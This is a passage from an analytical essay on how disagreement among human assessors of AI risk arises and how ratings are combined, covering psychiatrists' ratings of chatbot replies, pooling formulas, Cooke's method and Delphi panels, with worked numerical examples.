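Assessors disagreed relatively strongly about suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, the mean absolute deviation was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies that might reinforce hallucinations also had a mean deviation of 0.60, although the paper's abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive categories. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p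 = 0.022), but it is small, and comparing categories near opposite ends of the ten ranked by disagreement makes a low p-value easier to get.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest ratings overall, began by asking "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B worried about replies so cold that the user would close the chat and not seek help again. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while A only required that a reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies rather than measurement error, and doubt that more calibration would resolve it.

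That may be true of boundaries, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers take the negative alpha on that scale, −0.203, to mean that "when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low". The positive ICC contradicts this. An ICC is positive only when the average covariance between pairs of assessors is positive, which means they tend to give their higher ratings to the same replies. The ICC's 95% confidence interval, 0.051 to 0.123, excludes zero, so the psychiatrists agreed slightly about which replies were better.

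The gap in strictness is also large enough to explain all of the negative alpha. The three psychiatrists' average ratings for boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. If their ratings had been otherwise unrelated, and each psychiatrist's ratings had a variance between 0.4 and 0.8, alpha would have been between −0.29 and −0.20. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, so there is little evidence of how C would have ranked them.

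The researchers also describe the harm scales inconsistently. In the results, they treat a high score as more harm. C gave the highest scores on both scales (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), and they infer that C saw the replies as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But in the appendix, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm" and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The methods section also gives 5 as the best score. The appendix is almost certainly right, because all three psychiatrists averaged about 4 or more for severity, and they can't have thought that typical replies from leading chatbots risked serious injury.

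On that reading, C was the strictest of the three about boundaries and empathy but the most lenient about harm. The coefficients would not change, provided that all three used the scale in the same direction. But the claim that C was uniformly demanding would be wrong, and a Rasch model with a single level of strictness for each person would misrepresent C badly.

The boundaries rubric may have caused part of the disagreement. A score of 2 is for a reply that has "no disclaimer" and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C based its score on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation, so both could defend their scores from the rubric's text. Asking about the disclaimer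 and the recommendation separately would show how much disagreement remained.

The psychiatrists may also have been judging different situations, because each had to imagine who was receiving the reply. B remarked that a colleague might picture someone else. Giving every psychiatrist the same short description of the user would test this. Accidental rating errors can't be assessed, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once.

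A panel of three is too small to show how common these philosophies are. Only one psychiatrist represented each, so the study can't separate a "safety-first" outlook from that person's habits, and all three trained in the United States. The researchers call the result an existence proof and ask for replications. They later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the answers on safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. But the psychiatrists polled were attending a presentation of the findings, and their answers don't show why they disagreed.

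Bentley and colleagues found much higher agreement on suicide, one of the most divisive topics. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Alpha was 0.77 across all their scales, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists. After training and practice, the clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave crisis resources, and they received general feedback after every 30 conversations. They all worked for the same company, which may have helped them agree.

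High agreement of this kind shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but they may still disagree with the rule. Under the clinicians' rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C could both have followed that instruction, whatever they thought of it, because the rubric had already settled the question that divided them. Even with the detailed form, the three clinicians were not unanimous in 25% of cases, and the most common clash was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

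### When one assessor finds several ratings reasonable

All these studies asked for one answer per question. An assessor who thinks either 2 or 4 would be reasonable still has to pick one, and the choice looks like a firm opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a task indeterminate when more than one answer is reasonable. It compares the usual forced choice with a response set, in which assessors tick every answer they consider reasonable.

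Suppose two panels of 100 people judge whether a reply is harmful or safe.

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Only "safe" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel E | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Panel F | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Suppose that a fifth of the 50 undecided people in panel E pick "harmful" when forced to choose. The panel then reports 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 votes for "harmful", the same number as panel F. But 70 people in panel E accept "harmful" as a reasonable answer, and only 30 in panel F do. A company that blocks a reply when at least half of the assessors would accept that label should block it on panel E's answers and allow it on panel F's. If the company used the forced choices, it would allow the reply in both cases.

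The forced-choice result also depends on how assessors tend to choose when undecided, which has little to do with the reply. If four-fifths of panel E's undecided members had erred on the side of caution, the count would have been 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, with no change in what anyone believed. To infer response sets from forced choices, an organiser has to know how undecided people choose, which could be estimated from a small sample of response sets. Guerdan and colleagues' mathematical model also allows for slips, but it assumes that everyone slips at the same rate and has the same habits when undecided, which is doubtful when some assessors are more cautious than others.

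These habits matter when companies choose an AI judge, a language model that rates the outputs of other AI systems. The standard method merges several human ratings into one "gold" label per item and picks the judge that matches those labels most often. In the example, panel E's majority label is "safe", so a judge that answered "harmful" would lose a point even though 70 of the 100 people found its answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. Using the standard methods, they selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they took indeterminacy into account.

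Someone may be quite sure what a reply will lead to and still think that two labels fit it, so a response set doesn't measure uncertainty about facts. Probabilities are more informative for a question with a factual answer, such as how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack. Response sets are better suited to loosely worded categories like the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. If A had ticked only 4 and C only 2, they would firmly disagree, but if both had ticked 2, 3 and 4, much of the gap between their ratings would come from the form.

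### When disagreement is noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein are much less inclined to attribute disagreement to principle. In their book *Noise* (2021), they define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical. At one insurance company, they found that two underwriters' prices for the same case typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

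They divide noise into differences in overall strictness, variation in one person's judgements between occasions, and differences in how people react to particular cases. Their remedies include splitting a judgement into parts, having people judge independently, and averaging the results. The clinicians' study supports the first two, since its raters used a detailed form, worked separately, and agreed well on a subject where the psychiatrists had agreed poorly.

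Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that variety is welcome in matters of taste. Their view conflicts with that of Jafari and colleagues mainly over the third type of noise, because a clinical philosophy also makes people react differently to particular cases. Whether these differences are unwanted depends on the job. If a company has decided what its chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide, and hires people to check that it does, any difference between their judgments is noise, whatever they think of the policy. If the company is still deciding what the policy should be, those differences are the information it needs.

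Showing two assessors each other's ratings and reasons can often reveal why they disagree. If one replies "I missed that", the difference was noise. If both understand the other's reasons and neither changes their rating, they probably differ in values or forecasts, and averaging would hide that. Assessors should compare ratings only after recording them independently, since people may give way to a confident colleague without being persuaded.

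Even when assessors disagree on principle, the results can be arbitrary. If a company sends each reply to one psychiatrist at random, a reply that never mentions being an AI may pass with psychiatrist A and fail with psychiatrist C. Neither has made a mistake, but the result depends on who was assigned the reply, just as an insurance customer's premium can depend on which underwriter sets it. Further training would not solve this unless the company first decided which standard to apply.

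## Combining several ratings into one

An organisation that needs a single figure can combine its assessors' ratings with a formula, which is called pooling. Pooling formulas take either ratings on a scale or probabilities. All discard some information, and the choice of formula can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

| Method | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The option that more than half of the assessors chose | The minority's answers, and how sure anyone was |
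| Median | The middle rating after sorting | How far the other ratings lie from the middle |
| Mean | Sum of the ratings / number of ratings | Whether the assessors clustered together or split into camps |
| Linear pool | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where p is an assessor's probability, w is their weight and the weights add up to 1 | Who believed what, and whether the doubt lay within assessors or between them |
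| Geometric pool of odds | Pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …, where o = p/(1 − p) | Who believed what, and how far apart they were |
| Cooke's method | A linear pool with weights based on a test | The same as a linear pool, plus most of what low scorers believed |

If five assessors rate a risk 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the majority vote and the median are both 1, while the mean is 2.6. If one of the first three changes their rating to 5, the majority vote and the median jump to 5, but the mean rises only to 3.4. The median's advantage is that one careless or dishonest assessor usually can't move it far.

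Votes on verbal ratings can hide large differences in the probabilities assessors have in mind. Morgan (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes asking senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to certain words. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, so a unanimous vote for "likely" could have hidden a disagreement that large.

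### Why averaging often helps

The best argument for pooling is a piece of algebra:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the assessors − variance of their ratings

Each assessor's error is the error of the average rating plus the difference between that assessor's rating and the average. If we square these sums and average them across assessors, the cross terms cancel, because differences from an average add up to zero. The average squared error of the assessors therefore equals the squared error of the average rating plus the average squared difference from it.

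Suppose the true level of panel B's risk turns out to be 4. The panel's ratings were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the squared errors are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 1, which average 3. The variance of the ratings is 2. The panel's mean rating is 3, and its squared error is 1, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (3 − 2). The mean's squared error can never be larger than the assessors' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The assessor who said 4 did better than the mean, but nobody knew beforehand which assessor would be right.

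The gain from averaging comes from errors that point in different directions. Suppose five assessors give ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the truth is 5. Their average squared error is 9.4 and the variance of their ratings is only 0.4, so the mean still has a squared error of 9. Adding more assessors with the same bias would not help, since they would all be about three points too low. A panel that relied on one flawed test report could easily share a bias like this.

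Errors can also be partly shared. If any two assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and there is no overall bias, the average of five ratings has an expected squared error 60% as large as one assessor's. Adding more assessors cannot bring it below 50%. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy.

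The identity assumes that a true value exists and that the steps on the scale are equal. It also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is a poor assumption if underestimating a risk could lead to a catastrophe. The average can be inaccurate even when the variance is large, because a large variance shows only that the average did much better than the typical assessor, who may have been far from the truth.

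### Two assessors at 1% and 40%

Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%. With equal weights, the linear pool is (1% + 40%)/2 = 20.5%.

For the geometric pool, the odds are 1/99 = 0.0101 and 40/60 = 0.667. Their product is 0.00673, and its square root is 0.082. Converting back to a probability gives 0.082/1.082, or about 7.6%.

If a policy requires extra safeguards at 10%, a company that uses the linear pool has to add them and a company that uses the geometric pool does not, even though their assessors hold the same opinions. A company should therefore choose its formula before it sees the ratings, or it could pick whichever one gives the answer it wants.

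The geometric pool is much more sensitive to very small probabilities than the linear pool. If the first assessor had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool would have fallen only to 20.0%, but the geometric pool to 0.8%. If one assessor says 0%, the geometric pool is zero even if everyone else says 40%.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to this sensitivity, arguing that one unreliable source can shift a geometric pool without limit and that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. If the expert who gave the higher figure may well be right, it matters little whether the other said 1% or 0.01%. In the replies, several readers pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where medians and averaged log odds (equivalent to a geometric pool of odds) had been more accurate than averaged probabilities. That is good evidence for the kinds of question Metaculus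 asks and later resolves, but it may not apply to AI catastrophes, which have no past outcomes to score forecasts against.

Which formula is correct depends on how the assessors arrived at their numbers, according to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*. A weighted average is right when one of several alternative accounts applies and the weights are the chances of each. If the assessors began with the same prior (their probability before seeing any evidence) and then saw independent evidence, the odds should be multiplied:

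pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − prior)/prior

The last factor is needed because each assessor's odds already include the prior, which should count only once. These assumptions lead to very different results when applied to 1% and 40%.

| What the organiser assumes | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| One assessor's account is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one (linear pool) | 20.5% |
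| Independent evidence and a 50% prior, but both assessors' log odds are twice what their evidence supports (geometric pool) | 7.6% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 50% | 0.7% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 10% | 5.7% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 5% | 11.3% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 1% | 40% |

In the last row, the assessor at 1% is still at the prior, so their evidence has no net effect and the result reflects only the other assessor's evidence. Three of the six results cross the 10% threshold, but none reaches 50%. The formulas would therefore score the same on a test that only counted correct yes-or-no answers at 50%, a problem that Tammet and colleagues also demonstrate.

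Independent evidence can justify a combined rating outside the range of the individual ratings. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's view should probably make the doctor more confident, but a linear pool with equal weights gives 96.5%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that fixed-weight averages of forecasts are under-confident in this way. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of combining evidence. They favour the geometric pool when assessors share their information and multiplication when each has private information.

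### Cooke's method

The 20.5% figure depends on giving both assessors equal weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, instead weights assessors by how well they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn.

As *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains, assessors usually give three values for each seed question. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. If they are well calibrated, the true answers will fall into the four resulting bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The method measures how far an assessor's results depart from those shares:

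departure = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bands

The calibration score depends on the number of seed questions and on how far the share of true answers that fell into each band differs from the share that should have. It is the probability that a well-calibrated assessor would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. An assessor's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

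With 20 seed questions, about two true answers should fall outside an assessor's range. Suppose four fall outside one assessor's range and eight fall outside another's, half above the range and half below, with the remaining answers split evenly around the middle value. Their calibration scores are 0.62 and 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first assessor gets 99% of the weight, so the second has almost no influence on the result. The combined catastrophe estimate would be 1.4% if the first assessor was the one who said 1%, and 39.6% if the first assessor was the one who said 40%.

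Supporters have tested the method by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* compares performance weights with equal weights across 62 studies and concludes that performance weights work better. But the comparison scores each combination on calibration and narrowness, the same qualities the method uses to set its weights, so it may somewhat overstate the method's advantage.

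A separate test, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), applied Cooke weights to a panel of language models answering multiple-choice questions. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. Weighting the models by accuracy alone gave about 85.1%.

Critics object that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions, and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, so assessors can sometimes improve their expected scores by misreporting their beliefs. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables* adds that the score assumes independent seed questions. If ten questions all depend on how many cyberattacks happened in one unusual year, a well-calibrated assessor may miss most of them together, and the formula will count each miss as a separate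 failure.

Suitable seed questions are hard to find for AI risk. An organiser could ask about benchmark scores or the number of reported incidents, but skill at predicting these may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Morgan doubts more generally that experts have much skill at predicting outcomes that depend on how people and societies behave, as many AI risks do.

### New evidence and independence

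A linear pool can't reliably distinguish a contested rating from shared uncertainty, whatever its weights. With equal weights, the linear pools for panels B and C are identical, giving 20% to every level. The geometric pools differ, but only because panel B's is undefined. For every level, at least one assessor on that panel gives a probability of zero, so all the products are zero.

Another objection is that the linear pool can depend on whether assessors update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the two assessors at 1% and 40% see a worrying test result. Both agree that the result had an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not, so each assessor's odds of catastrophe increase by a factor of four.

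| Order | Linear pool | Geometric pool of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each assessor updates (to 3.9% and 72.7%), then the organiser pools | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| The organiser pools, then updates the result | 50.8% | 24.7% |

Elkin and Pettigrew point out that this could matter if a company's board were liable for harm when its collective probability exceeded a threshold. With a 50% threshold, the board in this example would be liable under one order but not the other. They cite a theorem by Madansky (1964) that only "dictatorial" linear pools, which give one assessor all the weight, avoid the problem in every case.

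However, they don't consider the problem fatal, because the weights arguably ought to change when evidence arrives. Before the test, the assessor at 1% gave the worrying result a 20.6% chance and the assessor at 40% gave it a 44% chance. The second assessor predicted it better and so should get more weight. Raiffa (1968) showed that each weight should be multiplied by the probability that the assessor gave to the evidence, and then rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The weights become 32% and 68%, and the weighted average of the updated ratings, 3.9% and 72.7%, is 50.8%, the same as when the organiser pooled first. The reply works only if the organiser updates the weights instead of taking a simple average after every round of testing.

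Linear pooling can also make two events dependent when every assessor considers them independent. Suppose one assessor gives a 10% chance that a model is capable of a serious cyberattack and a 10% chance that its safeguards fail. Another gives 90% for each. Both think the two events are independent, so they put the chance of both at 1% and 81% respectively. The linear pool gives 50% for each event and 41% for both, although independence would imply 25%. Under the pooled probabilities, learning that the model is capable raises the chance that its safeguards fail from 50% to 82%, although neither assessor thinks it should change that chance at all.

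That inference makes sense for an outsider who doesn't know which assessor to trust. Finding that the model is capable would suggest that the second assessor is right, and that assessor also expects the safeguards to fail. But it would be wrong to report the inference as the panel's view of how capability and safeguards are related. Elkin and Pettigrew take this failure more seriously than the one about updating, because a group that bets on such probabilities can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

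The geometric pool avoids the problem in this example. It gives each of the four combinations (capable or not, fail or not) a probability of 25%, which preserves independence. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that the geometric pool preserves independence whenever each assessor's whole distribution factorises into independent parts. It can still break the independence of two events if the assessors also distinguish finer possibilities within them, so Elkin and Pettigrew are right that it does not always preserve independence.

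Another difficulty is that dividing an outcome into finer categories can change the result of geometric pooling. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of a dry day. One gives light rain a chance of 1/3 and heavy rain 1/6, and the other reverses them. The pooled chance of a dry day is 50% if the organiser pools only "rain" and "no rain", but about 51.5% if the organiser pools all three outcomes. On a severity scale, the pooled chance of a catastrophe could similarly depend on how many levels the rubric has for smaller harms.

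No formula has all the properties that people want. When there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools always preserve a probability on which everyone agrees and calculate an event's pooled probability from the assessors' probabilities for that event alone. Any formula with both properties must either give different answers depending on whether updating happens before or after pooling, or let one assessor determine the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that some statisticians consider these inconsistencies less important than they seem, because a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. That is a reasonable defence of pooling as a summary, but it is less persuasive if a company then treats the pooled number as its own belief and updates it with each new test.

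### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes can produce a contradiction even when every assessor is consistent. Suppose three assessors agree that a model's risk is high if and only if the model can cause serious harm and its safeguards fail.

| | The model is capable | The safeguards fail | The risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor 3 | No | Yes | No |
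| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A release board would therefore approve the model if it voted only on the conclusion, but block it if it voted on the premises and drew the conclusion from those votes.

This is the discursive dilemma, which generalises a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of it and an impossibility theorem by Pettit and Christian List. The theorem shows that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all assessors alike, treat all propositions alike and always reach a complete and consistent verdict. Voting only on the premises gives up equal treatment of the propositions, since the group no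 longer votes on the conclusion.

Averaging removes the outright contradiction. If each "yes" counts as 100% and each "no" as 0%, the linear pool gives a 67% chance that the model is capable, a 67% chance that the safeguards fail and a 33% chance of both. These probabilities are consistent, but the pooled chance that the safeguards fail drops to 50% if the model is capable, so averaging has again created a connection between capability and safeguard failure that none of the assessors proposed.

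The votes on the premises are worth publishing because assessors 2 and 3 reject the conclusion for different reasons. Assessor 2 trusts the safeguards, and assessor 3 doubts that the model is capable. If a new test convinces assessor 3 that it is, the verdict changes to "high" by two votes to one. A reader who saw only the original result, two to one against, would not know that one capability test could reverse it.

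### Assessors with different causal models

Some researchers who collect expert opinions think it is often better not to combine them. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996), the climate researcher David Keith argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct, although an equal-weight average treats it as one.

The way organisers recruit panels makes this worse. Morgan, who worked with Keith on a survey of climate experts, explains that the aim is usually to include every major school of thought, not to draw a representative sample. The organiser therefore partly decides how many experts come from each school. If three assessors expect AI to improve slowly and put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and a fourth expects rapid improvement and says 40%, their average is 10.75%. Adding another assessor who says 1%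 lowers the average to 8.8%, back under a 10% threshold, even though no one has changed their mind or learned anything new about AI.

Morgan objects that when experts rely on very different models of how something works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. He generally prefers to show the range. His interviews also suggest why experts with the same evidence can remain far apart. When an interviewer mentioned a study that conflicted with an expert's answer, the expert had sometimes forgotten it, but more often knew it and distrusted how its instruments were calibrated. A pooled number omits that reason, which another researcher might have been able to check.

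Morgan is firmest about cases where the pooled opinions feed into a non-linear model, meaning one whose output does not change in proportion to its inputs. Suppose a risk model multiplies the number of attempted cyberattacks per year by the chance that each succeeds. One expert expects 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success, because AI will mainly help amateurs. Another expects 2 attempts with a 50% chance, because it will mainly help professionals. Both expect one successful attack a year. But if the organiser averages the inputs, the model receives 51 attempts with a 25.5% chance of success and predicts 13 successful attacks. The error arises because averaging combines one expert's high number of attempts with the other's high chance of success. Running the model once for each expert and pooling the results would give one successful attack, as both experts expect.

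Defenders of pooling have a good reply to the objection about different causal models. If one of several models is right and nobody knows which, the laws of probability require averaging their predictions, weighting each by the chance that its model is right. This is the case in which Tammet and colleagues find that averaging is correct. The average may not match any expert's opinion, but it is still a reasonable belief for someone who doesn't know which model is right.

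This reply does not fully answer Keith, because the organiser still has to choose the weights, and counting how many experts favour each model is a poor way to do it. An organiser who believes that the slow-progress model has a 70% chance of being right can state that weight and report 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%. That number is the organiser's own belief, based on the experts' predictions, and should carry the organiser's name. If the organiser also publishes the separate predictions, readers who would weight the models differently can recalculate it.

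Another defence of pooling is practical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on medical statistics, notes that a larger model often needs one distribution as an input, and that running it with every combination of experts and other assumptions may not be feasible. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* repeats Keith's warning but accepts that organisers sometimes have to aggregate. Pooling also need not imply that the experts agree. Cooke (2007) writes that uncertain experts will typically disagree, and that they come to agree through "the scientific method itself".

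Organisers can also publish a pooled figure beside the range. The European Food Safety Authority calculated both in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), its reassessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. For each dose, it calculated an equally weighted average of the experts' probabilities and an "envelope" from the lowest to the highest. For the two AI assessors, the same approach would give an average of 20.5% and an envelope of 1% to 40%. The average is above the 10% threshold, but the envelope shows that one assessor puts the risk well below it.

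## Discussion rounds that seek agreement

An organiser can show assessors one another's ratings and reasons and ask them to rate again, instead of pooling the ratings with a formula. Some differences then disappear because an assessor had misread the question or has learned something new, and others because an assessor would rather not stand apart from the group. The final ratings can look identical either way, so it matters how the organiser runs the discussion and whether they keep the first ratings.

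### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that advised the military, developed it in the early 1950s for questions on which they had little data. It usually has five steps:

1. The organiser recruits a panel and writes the questions. *The Delphi Method*, a guide to forecasting, suggests 5 to 20 experts from different places and institutions.
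2. Each assessor answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organiser removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons.
4. Each assessor rates again, and may keep or change the earlier rating.
5. The organiser repeats steps 3 and 4 until a stopping rule applies.

The stopping rule affects the result. An organiser can fix the number of rounds in advance, stop once the ratings no longer change, or continue until the panel agrees. A panel stuck at 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 would report a stable disagreement if it stopped when ratings no longer changed, but if agreement were required, it would have to continue until somebody gave way or dropped out.

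In an early trial of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth round, the highest was only two or three times the lowest. Nobody has been able to check which answers were closest to the truth, so the trial is evidence that Delphi brings estimates closer together, but not that it makes them more accurate.

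An open meeting differs from Delphi mainly in that people know who is speaking. The first speaker or the most senior person can sway the rest, and a junior colleague may keep quiet. But if two assessors mean different things by "severe", they may find out within a minute in a meeting, while a Delphi panel may need a whole round.

### Conformity and accuracy

The classic evidence on conformity comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. A participant sat among actors and had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants gave it too about 37% of the time, while people working alone almost never made a mistake. Participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, which supports Delphi's use of anonymity. When one actor gave the right answer, participants followed the majority about a quarter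 as often.

Anonymous estimates still influence the people who see them. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues paid 144 students for accurate answers to factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. Over five rounds, students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers. They became more confident, but their collective estimates did not become noticeably more accurate.

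Convergence can improve the average accuracy of a panel's members without making the panel's mean more accurate. In panel B, the ratings run from 1 to 5 and the true level is 4. If all five members move to 3, their average squared error falls from 3 to 1. But the mean is still 3, so the panel is as wrong as before, and it has lost the spread that would have warned a reader.

For the mean to improve, the people furthest from the truth have to move the most. If the members at 1 and 2 move up to 3 and the others don't move, the mean rises to 3.6. If the members at 4 and 5 move down to 3 instead, it falls to 2.4. Supporters of Delphi expect the people furthest from the truth to move the most, because people who know little about a question have more reason to defer. That is plausible when the knowledgeable members can show what they know, but less so when nobody has much evidence.

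Delphi panels have performed moderately well in experiments. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that they were more accurate than the average of independent ratings in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, the panels were more accurate five times, less accurate once and about equal twice. Many of these studies, though, tested students on almanac questions. The encyclopedia article *Delphi method* describes a business case in which a panel predicted a new product's sales over two years to within 3–4%, while quantitative methods were off by 10–15%, but it calls the method's overall accuracy mixed. In all these cases the right answer eventually became known, so they are a doubtful guide to panels on AI catastrophe.

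### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used Delphi for their survey of 24 AI risks. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three. Depending on the risk, between 34 and 163 people said they had expertise in it. Besides severity, the experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are, from AI developers to members of the public, and how responsible each is for addressing the risk. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy.

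In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, one another's anonymous comments, and summaries, some of them AI-generated. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, so an unchanged rating could come from an expert who reconsidered and kept it or from one who clicked past the question.

For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings lying within one point of the median and a majority matching it exactly. The paper gives different versions of the second condition. The methods section requires more than 60% of experts to match the median, a supplement requires more than 50%, and the chart captions mention only the first condition. If 55% of experts chose 5, 37% chose 4, and the rest chose lower ratings, this would count as consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the methods section's.

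The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable and disagree about the middling cases. Some of that gap may come from the consensus rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires more than half the experts to choose 5, so these pairings always meet the supplement's majority condition. A pairing with a median of 3 can fail that condition even when every expert is within one point of the median, for example if 30% choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4.

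If the researchers used only the 90% condition, this explanation no longer applies and the gap is more striking, because the band around 3 covers three levels of the scale, one more than the band around 5. Either way, a median of "moderately vulnerable" without consensus may hide a split, like panel B's "3".

According to the paper, disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical, while disagreement about responsibility is largely normative. Its example of a normative disagreement is whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm from interacting AI systems. The answer depends on how much weight to give to distant causes and who in a supply chain should be liable.

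The experts' comments suggest that definitions also caused problems on both scales. One expert doubted that users are vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because developers and deployers are the ones exposed to the attack, even if users suffer in the end. This dispute is about the meaning of "vulnerable", so better data would not settle it. On fraud, another expert rated regulators "minimally responsible" on the grounds that judges are not responsible for crimes. Someone who rated regulators highly could agree with that comment and still think regulators have a duty to make companies act, so the two may differ less in their values than they appear to.

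### The spread behind a 21.5% average

The consensus rule did not apply to severity, because the experts gave probabilities for the levels of harm instead of single ratings. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

The interval from 17% to 26% measures how precisely the survey estimated the mean. It doesn't mean that most experts put the risk in that range. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the mean changed from one to the next. With a hundred times as many experts, the interval would shrink to about one percentage point, even if they disagreed just as much.

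The interval allows a rough estimate of how far apart the experts were. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. This interval is 9.5 points wide, so the standard error is about 2.42 points. Up to 120 experts rated the risk. The standard deviation is about 26.5 points if all 120 answered, or 24 if only 100 did. Anyone can check this estimate against the individual answers, which are in a public dataset.

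A standard deviation larger than the mean is a sign of very lopsided answers, because no one can give a probability below zero. For example, in an invented panel of 120 experts, 70 say 5%, 30 say 25% and 20 say 74%. The mean is 21.5% and the interval runs from about 17% to 26%, almost the same as the published figures. Only a quarter of the panel gave an answer inside that interval, and more than half put the risk below 10%.

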